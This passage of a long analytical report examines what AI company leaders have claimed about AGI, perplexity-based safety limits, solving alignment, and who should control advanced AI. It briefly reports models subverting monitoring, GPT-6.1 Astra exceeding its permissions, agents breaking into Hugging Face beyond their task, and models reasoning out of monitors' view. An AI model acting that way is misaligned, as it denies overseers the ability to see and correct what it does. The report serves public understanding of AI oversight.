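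Altman could have learned this from experience. AI improved gradually and unevenly, so a single threshold for AGI made less sense in 2025 than it had in 2018. But the change was also convenient, because a company that says AGI is near and will matter little can claim to have achieved it without facing the questions its earlier warnings would raise. The principles appeared the day before Microsoft and OpenAI announced the end of the AGI clause. The timing does not show that one caused the other, but by then OpenAI had less reason to care about the term.

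Altman's 2026 warnings about superintelligence may concern much the same systems that he called AGI in 2023, so comparing his old and new quotations requires checking which term he was using.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much a claim about AGI can depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

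OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Next Web complained in a headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model". Depending on which score they used, reporters could write that Astra was still well behind people or that it had caught up.

The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models, while the score with OpenAI's features may give a better idea of what customers can get from Astra. Neither score would show whether Astra met the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because that definition is about economically valuable work and people aren't paid to solve these puzzles.

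### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist asked developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure that is not defined in terms of AGI, and to base shared safety standards on it (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

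*perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )*

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token after seeing the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The exponential of 1.39 is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

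OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which would be 1.39 in this example. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what the models could do at different scores. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
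| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that developers mostly draw out abilities a model acquired while learning to predict text. If better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, a limit on how well models predict text would apply before anyone knew what those abilities were. But he admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which prediction score. A regulator would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities it would prevent.

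The scores also leave out much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki concedes, in a list of weaknesses reprinted in Mint's *Explained*, that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have affected the larger GPT-4.5 but otherwise done little to restrain OpenAI in those years, while its models learned to reason. Developers could stay within such a limit and still improve their models through methods the score misses.

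Perplexity is difficult to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/8. If one model treats it as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 8. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although the two predictions are equally good. Suleyman suggested counting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models would then score 0.25, which is 3 bits divided by 12 letters.

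Companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI's scores come from a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft got permission to use the snapshot and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison was fair because both companies used the same tokens, but it measures only how well the models predict one company's code. OpenAI admits that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's published curve comes from a measurement error.

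Even a perfect score would be an odd measure of intelligence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers point out that low perplexity does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict common human mistakes. Brock objects to treating intelligence as an amount and quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test".

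Developers could still use perplexity as a warning sign alongside other tests, as OpenAI proposes. Publishing the scores also showed competitors where OpenAI stood, so the company gave up more than it would have by publishing another essay about superintelligence. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

### Pace, pause and "if not developed carefully"

Ordinary words such as "pace" can be as open to interpretation as a disputed definition. "Pace" means only that work goes more slowly than it might have, and nobody outside a company knows how fast it would otherwise have gone. Employees who want a slowdown and investors who fear one can both accept the word. Outsiders can see whether a "pause" has happened, because it means that work stops.

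The title of Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", also left it unclear who "we" were. Anthropic states in its prospectus, as quoted by Thezvi, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", though a reader of the essay might have thought it did. Amodei openly rejects a pause, but in September he was vague about how much Anthropic itself would slow down.

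Leaders also commonly hedge by saying that AI could be catastrophic "if not developed carefully". The condition is reasonable if the speaker explains what careful development would involve. Otherwise the statement fits any outcome, since after a disaster the speaker can say that somebody was careless. The statement also suggests that the speaker's own company, which presumably thinks it is careful, can keep developing AI.

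Pachocki tried to avoid this problem by asking for a concrete milestone before developers cross a limit, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. Altman and Brockman took up his idea but were less definite. In the OpenAI essay, they give reasons for loosening a limit but none for tightening one, and they say that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is unfair, because the published scores would help outsiders see whether OpenAI had crossed a limit once developers had agreed on one.

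## What leaders claim about solving alignment

Under a system like Pachocki's, developers could go past a limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Whether they could show this depends on how well anyone can align a very capable model. Leaders have made a few claims about alignment that are specific enough to check. OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 to learn how to align superintelligence, and Amodei set a 2027 target for detecting problems inside models. Neither date has passed, but OpenAI closed the team responsible for its goal less than a year after setting it.

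### Four years to align a superintelligence

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called making superintelligence safe an open research question. That July, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team that aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years. The company said superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. It also acknowledged that it had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI or stop it from "going rogue".

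At the time, developers aligned chatbots largely by asking people to rate answers and training the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. This fails when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, for example when the answer is a million lines of computer code. The team therefore wanted to build a trustworthy AI researcher, about as good at alignment research as a person, and have it solve the rest of the problem, as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarised the plan. OpenAI would run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power. To make sure they could trust it, the team planned to:

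- use other AI systems to help judge its work on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and study how it applied its training to tasks nobody could supervise;
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings;
- deliberately train some misaligned models and check that the tests caught them.

The obvious objection is that the plan is circular, because people must align the first AI researcher before they can rely on its advice about alignment. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but was deeply sceptical of the plan, and didn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. The team could reply that a system no more capable than a person is easier to check than a superintelligence. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this might not last, since future models might learn to detect and undermine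 supervision during training. In 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which models had subverted monitoring.

OpenAI said it might not succeed but was optimistic. It also set itself the demanding standard of convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. By the end of November 2026, with about seven months left, OpenAI was not claiming to have met that standard.

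### What happened to the computing power

OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power, or "compute", it had "secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

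*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that amount, citing six people familiar with the team's work. They said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Tech Brew, summarising an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. If the company had 10,000 chips in July 2023, it might have owed the team 2,000 chips in each of the four years, or 500 a year for a total of 2,000. It could also have provided 100 or 200 a year at first and most of the 2,000 in the fourth year. The New Yorker's figure fits only this last reading, but a company planning to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year would be unlikely to close the team in the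 first. OpenAI could argue that it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to this one team, since it expected many teams to contribute. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented losing out to other teams for chips. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he added. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees who criticised the company could lose their shares. Altman said the company had never enforced this provision and would remove it.

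Sutskever had announced his own departure a few days earlier and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His statement is weaker evidence than Leike's because, according to Kahn, he had played no part in directing the team since the failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier and no longer had access to its work. Within weeks, Sutskever had founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike had joined Anthropic.

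After the two men left, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. Campbell, a former employee, gave a later date when she testified in court in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both the Superalignment team and her own, which worked on readiness for AGI. The earlier date is more reliable because reporters covered the closure at the time. Campbell said it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

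Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future models safe. Legg had made a good argument for this in 2011, that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works. But OpenAI had created the team because it expected its existing methods to fail on superintelligence, and testing weaker models can't show that those methods would work on it. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

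### Altman, Amodei and Musk in 2025

In January 2025, less than eight months after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Altman claimed in an essay called "Reflections" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He added that the company was turning its attention to superintelligence, but he expressed no similar confidence about alignment. For safety, he relied on releasing systems in stages, which works only if the first serious failure is small enough to recover from. In "The Gentle Singularity" that June, he still listed alignment as a problem to solve. He never claimed that OpenAI had solved it, but his confidence about building superintelligence had grown much faster than the evidence that anyone could control it.

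Amodei was more openly worried in "The Urgency of Interpretability", which he published that April. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Developers can see every number in a model but mostly can't tell what the numbers mean, so they judge the model by its behaviour. A deceptive model might behave well during tests. Amodei hoped researchers would eventually be able to examine a model's insides, much as doctors use scans to examine a brain. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

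That goal was more ambitious than his forecast. He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the dangerous systems might well arrive before anyone could inspect them properly. He concluded that governments and companies should speed up interpretability research and use export controls to gain time for it. In September 2026, he still listed studying the insides of models among the things for which he wanted more time.

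When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he set no deadline for solving alignment but said the safest approach was to build a very curious AI that seeks the truth. He argued that such a system would want to understand the universe and would keep humanity around because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

But being curious about something doesn't imply caring about its welfare. Scientists who find mice interesting still dissect them. A curious machine might want to experiment on people, or keep a few as samples and use everyone else's resources to build telescopes. Knowing the truth isn't enough either, because a machine could fully understand what people want and give it no weight. For the theory to work, Musk would still have to solve the alignment problem of making the AI care about people as well as find them interesting.

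Musk's claim about superintelligence has no date or test, so nobody can check it yet. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler in posts on X, and the company apologised. The episode is weak evidence of what a truly curious superintelligence would do, but it shows that xAI could not reliably produce the truth-seeking AI it wanted, even at Grok's level of ability.

### What the companies reported in 2026

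Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a test, researchers can catch it before it acts. Monitoring this reasoning is one of the more useful safety methods, but it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that determines its actions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. In November 2026 it said that models in general had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Brockman explained that advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI may therefore know less about what its best models are doing than it knew about weaker ones.

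Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, and news broke in September that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. It is encouraging that OpenAI found the problem and acted on it, at some commercial cost. But staying within permissions is a basic part of alignment, and OpenAI could not get its newest flagship model to do it reliably three years after promising to solve the much harder problem of aligning superintelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also gone beyond their task.

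Anthropic's assessment worsened too. During 2026, the reports it publishes with each major model, called system cards, went from describing the risk from misalignment as "very low" to calling it "low". Without numbers, readers can't tell how much the risk rose. But a company has a commercial reason to keep the more reassuring wording, so the change is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers thought the risk had grown.

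Anthropic has also reported on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team proposed building such systems in 2023, and work on the idea has continued since the team was disbanded. If these systems work well, they could help safety research keep up with rapid AI progress. They also make the old objection to Superalignment more pressing, because researchers who can't check an AI system's work may adopt a flawed method and use it to train the next model.

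### Whether good choices are enough

Amodei makes the most optimistic of the current claims, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In his November 2026 essay, he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

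Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". The theory is that companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level if they do their jobs very well and are moderately cautious. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts the theory without arguing for it. He also thinks Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's "race to the top". He wants a much better safety case, meaning a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

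His complaint is fair, although Amodei's essay contains the beginnings of an argument. Companies have shown some willingness to hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But they will know to hold a model back only if they can detect that something is wrong with it. OpenAI says this is getting harder, and interpretability can't yet make up for that. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports Amodei's claim that choices matter much more strongly than it supports his claim that good choices would be enough.

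Altman and Brockman doubt that solving alignment completely would be enough. In 2023 OpenAI defined the problem as ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. A perfectly aligned system would presumably shut down if told to, but people would need to know when to give that order. If they can't follow the system's reasons or foresee the results of its advice, they may end up approving whatever it recommends. According to Business Today, Altman described the outcome he wants to avoid by saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador." A Labrador may be well cared for, but it makes none of the important decisions.

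Altman and Brockman don't argue for their view in much detail either. But they claim only that a system far beyond human understanding "may" be beyond control, and a warning that something may go wrong needs less evidence than an assurance that the risk can be very small.

Altman has adjusted his confidence to the evidence, but late. As recently as April 2026, Tech Brew quoted him saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". When the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." By 30 November, after the break-in and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman was writing, in the post that NDTV Profit reprinted, that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the immediate term.

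In response to the evidence, Amodei now wants to slow down, which he did not want in 2023. His belief that people can build AI safely has changed much less. He says he has held it since before he founded Anthropic, when there were no capable models to test it on. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it lost this belief, but he has not said which test result or incident would change his mind.

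## Who leaders say should control advanced AI

Most of the leaders say that no single person should control advanced AI, but several of them have sought or kept unusual control over a company that hopes to build it. No regulator in the United States can yet order these companies to end a training run, so whether Anthropic ever stops depends on Amodei and the few people who can overrule him. Much the same is true of its American rivals.

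### The founders' emails

In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that a foundation should own the first general AI and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, he wrote, "the 5 of us would decide". The five he had in mind were himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's posts. A month earlier, Altman had written that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That is a reason to want a rival to Google, but not for five rich men to have the final say over how the AI is used.

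OpenAI publicly promised to spread AI widely, but in January 2016 Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the results, but OpenAI could keep the science to itself. The public would then depend on whoever ran OpenAI to share the benefits. Musk feared that Hassabis would have the same kind of power. He wrote that February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

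By the summer of 2017 the founders wanted far more money for computing power and began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to notes that Musk's associate Shivon Zilis sent him in August, Brockman and Sutskever's one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They seemed willing to give Musk nearly full control for the first two or three years, provided he was certain to lose it afterwards.

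On 13 September Musk set out terms under which he would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He called a quarter of the votes, his share on a 16-member board, his minimum comfort level, and wrote that if everyone else opposed him, "we should probably lose".

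The same email undercut this promise with a rule that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a candidate, so Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven and preserved his majority. The other founders could have blocked his candidates too, but that would also have left his majority in place.

A week later Brockman and Sutskever objected. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from pressing the point earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly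 committed to staying. He left the board the following February.

In the email, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Altman became chief executive in 2019. OpenAI has since said that it refused Musk's terms because absolute control by any individual was against its mission.

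### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity to which he had given $38 million into a for-profit business without his knowledge. He wanted the court to remove Altman from the board. By then, Musk owned a competitor, xAI.

At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Musk and Altman each presented himself as the one who had tried to prevent a concentration of power. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk asked the court, "do you really want Microsoft controlling artificial general intelligence?" Altman testified on 12 May that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person could control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to Fortune (2026). He said Musk had first suggested taking 90 per cent of the equity, DW reported. Altman recalled that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's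 control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children.

The emails support Altman on the main point, since they show Musk asking for a majority. They also support Musk's testimony, reported by PBS, that he expected his share to shrink. But they contain no binding promise, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the jury Musk had refused to sign one. The evidence for the remark about Musk's children is Altman's memory of a conversation almost nine years earlier, and he had a strong interest in winning the case.

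Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI out of the trial. According to Fortune, she said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands", and that a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity.

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their role was advisory, but the judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip that question if they found the claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis.

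Musk said he would appeal, but because other claims were still before the same court, he first needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May. As of 10 August, according to Mondaq, she had not issued it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In the remaining claims, which are mostly about competition, Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting where OpenAI's investors can put their money and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. The judge doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments and appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

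### The board that could fire Altman

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Altman said that people shouldn't trust any one person with this technology, including him, and noted that OpenAI's board could fire him. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, he wanted everyone to have democratic control of large models in the near future. In May 2023, The Decoder reported, he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the public should democratically set the limits and goals of the most powerful systems, with users having "a lot of control" within those limits.

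That November the board did fire him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had clear legal authority and a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted to fire him. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

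The directors hurt their case by explaining so little, and a better-prepared board might have won. The employees weren't neutral judges, because many of them held a financial stake in OpenAI that could have become almost worthless. Still, a board that dismisses a chief executive needs a company left to run. Altman's claim that the board could fire him was legally true, but five months later that power turned out to have little practical effect.

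OpenAI then tried to weaken the non-profit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* criticized the plan and quoted what Altman had said in 2017: "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove directors. But almost the same people sat on both boards, so the non-profit's directors were largely overseeing themselves. State officials with legal powers had probably done more to preserve the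 non-profit's control than anything in OpenAI's own structure.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it described a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and would gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its directors. Owning no shares protects the trustees from the temptation OpenAI's staff faced. However, Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust has not had a public test like the one OpenAI's board failed.

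When a television interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered that nobody had, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people and companies making decisions about AI. Two months later, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that AI companies could use their power to, for example, "brainwash their massive consumer user base" (quoted in Axios). He doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could cope with this. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their AI as propaganda for themselves.

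These promises are sensible, but the companies would be enforcing them on themselves, and a leader who meant to seize power would hardly feel bound by a pledge. Amodei's later demand that regulators be able to stop a training run goes much further, because it would take a decision away from him.

### Musk's and Zuckerberg's votes

Musk has been consistent about how much control he wants. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 per cent of the votes, the share he had called his minimum in 2017. He said this would give him influence but still let others overrule him. In October 2025 he told investors that he didn't want to build a "robot army" if shareholders could throw him out. The next month they approved a pay plan that could raise his share to 25 per cent if Tesla met its targets.

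Musk had written that without a quarter of the votes he would prefer to build powerful robots outside Tesla. A quarter is well short of full control, and his distrust of everyone else with such robots gives him a reason to want a say. But if a threat to leave can overrule shareholders, they have less power than their votes suggest. OpenAI's directors had already found their own power limited in this way.

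Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so he doesn't need to threaten anyone to keep control. The other shareholders cannot remove him, even if they all vote together. His special shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. On those terms, a founder with 15 of a company's 100 shares would have 150 of its 235 votes, or 64 per cent. Founders defend such arrangements by arguing that they can ignore investors who want quick profits. A founder could use that freedom either to delay a dangerous model or to release one.

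Mark Zuckerberg promises individuals a "personal superintelligence", but as long as it runs on Meta's computers, Meta decides what it will do and can change or withdraw it.

### Altman's middle path

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". He criticised people so frightened of AI's risks that they would trade "a lot of liberty for safety", a remark aimed at Amodei, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Three weeks later, in his statement of 14 September, he agreed with Amodei about pacing. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as saying that the way to avoid both loss of control and concentrated power is "walking a narrow middle path", on which no single country or laboratory gains outsized power.

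Altman welcomed federal safety rules but didn't think companies should wait for them. OpenAI had started writing a safety case before any large round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expected to make a model much more capable. He also liked the idea of independent auditors. Until auditors can refuse permission, though, OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

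In November Altman and Brockman rejected the idea that people should gradually hand control over to AI. Business Today reports that Altman wanted companies to guard against accidental as well as deliberate transfers of control, and to take account of competitive pressure. Control could pass to AI by accident even if nobody favoured AI rule. If companies that let AI make more decisions move faster than those that don't, each manager has a reason to delegate a little more, and eventually people may be unable to take the decisions back.

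This leaves very little room for a middle path. OpenAI's leaders argue in their 30 November essay that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but competition would also push companies towards a handover. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about how fast AI is progressing while he runs one of the biggest AI companies: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is fair about OpenAI's own work, but Altman can't slow his rivals by himself.

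### Users, companies, an international body or elected governments

Leaders have proposed all four as the proper holders of control, and each proposal suits the people who make it.

Giving users control of advanced AI suits Zuckerberg and Altman, who both sell products to them. Whatever the sellers' motives, people with capable AI of their own depend less on a government or an employer. This independence is most secure when users can run a model on their own computers, because no company can then take it away. But companies also can't withdraw such a model from terrorists who have it, and Meta has become more cautious about releasing its models.

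Relying on many competing companies is convenient for OpenAI, since it is one of them and can continue its work. But a leader who cared only about his own power would prefer a monopoly, and customers and employees do benefit from having alternatives. In March 2016, Brockman argued in a draft reply to a Wired fact-checker that many AI agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That requires the good agents to be able to stop an attack in time. It also does little about loss of control, an objection already raised on the Slate Star Codex blog within days of OpenAI's launch.

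An international body would be the slowest to set up, so a company can call for one and expect to operate for years without its oversight. Altman has asked for international oversight since 2023, most recently at the United Nations. His best defence is that no national government can restrain developers in other countries, and that work on an international body should start early because setting it up would be slow. Such a body might also give some say to people outside the United States and China, who would share the consequences. Their influence would depend on the voting rules, which company heads rarely discuss.

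Amodei gives elected governments the largest role. The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against his proposals than against most, because a regulator could use them to stop Anthropic itself. The harder problem is that governments can misuse AI too. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons even though an elected president backed them. Many people will be glad it did, but a private company overruled the government on how the government could use AI. To address government misuse, Amodei would give regulators narrow powers with safeguards against political favouritism, but this leaves the military's use of AI largely unsettled.

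In July 2017, Brockman sent Musk a three-step plan in which OpenAI would begin as a non-profit, become a for-profit company and end as a government project. He gave dates for the first two steps but wrote "when: ??" beside the third.

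## Company leaders in China, Europe and other countries

Altman and Amodei both worry that one company or country could gain too much power over advanced AI. Several leaders outside the United States think American companies are already gaining that power. They talk about extinction much less, but some expect just as much from the technology. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba both look forward to AI that improves itself, which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

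### Self-improvement as a business plan

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that he had given two interviews to the Chinese business outlet Waves before his company became famous in January 2025. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the interviewer asked why his hedge fund, High-Flyer, wanted to build large AI models. Liang said the work had no direct connection with finance, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next.

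The second interview, from July 2024, appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. High-Flyer was then DeepSeek's only funder, and DeepSeek had committed to releasing all its models openly. Liang had no outside investors to impress, so he had less reason than most founders to exaggerate what AGI would do. He treated AGI mainly as a research problem, and the obstacle he complained about was the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

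By May 2026 DeepSeek had investors. It raised 50 billion yuan, 40 per cent of it from Liang himself, and a purported transcript of his four-hour meeting with them soon circulated online. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates a selection, which Liang has not confirmed. In it, he says, "We are now quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI," and that the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one sooner. According to the transcript, he expects no critical point in AI progress, but thinks progress may stop being linear as AI speeds up AI research. He also sees no limit yet to what larger language models can do.

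Liang gave the investors a fairly complete description of recursive self-improvement, but the published exchanges don't discuss its dangers. The investors chose the questions, and Liang may have discussed safety in the parts that The Low Down left out. Anthropic also told investors that AI would help build its successors, but American securities law gave it a reason to add what could go wrong.

Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, spoke more publicly about the same ambition. In September 2025 he told the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI now seemed certain but was only a beginning, and that AI would later become a superintelligence that could improve itself. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* reports that he expected AGI to free people from 80 per cent of routine work, and superintelligence to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers". ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech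 the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company, in an industry that usually talked about AI as a practical tool. The same column, published separately as *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), remarked that China had no prominent figure who, like the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, focused on existential risk.

Wu's company, Alibaba, sells computing power, and customers who believe that superintelligence is coming have a good reason to rent more of it. Wu predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world, and Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to be one of them, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025).

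Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, was more sceptical about the timing. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he said AGI was more than ten years away. Unlike others, he feared that AI was improving too slowly rather than too fast.

### Warnings from DeepSeek and Zhipu

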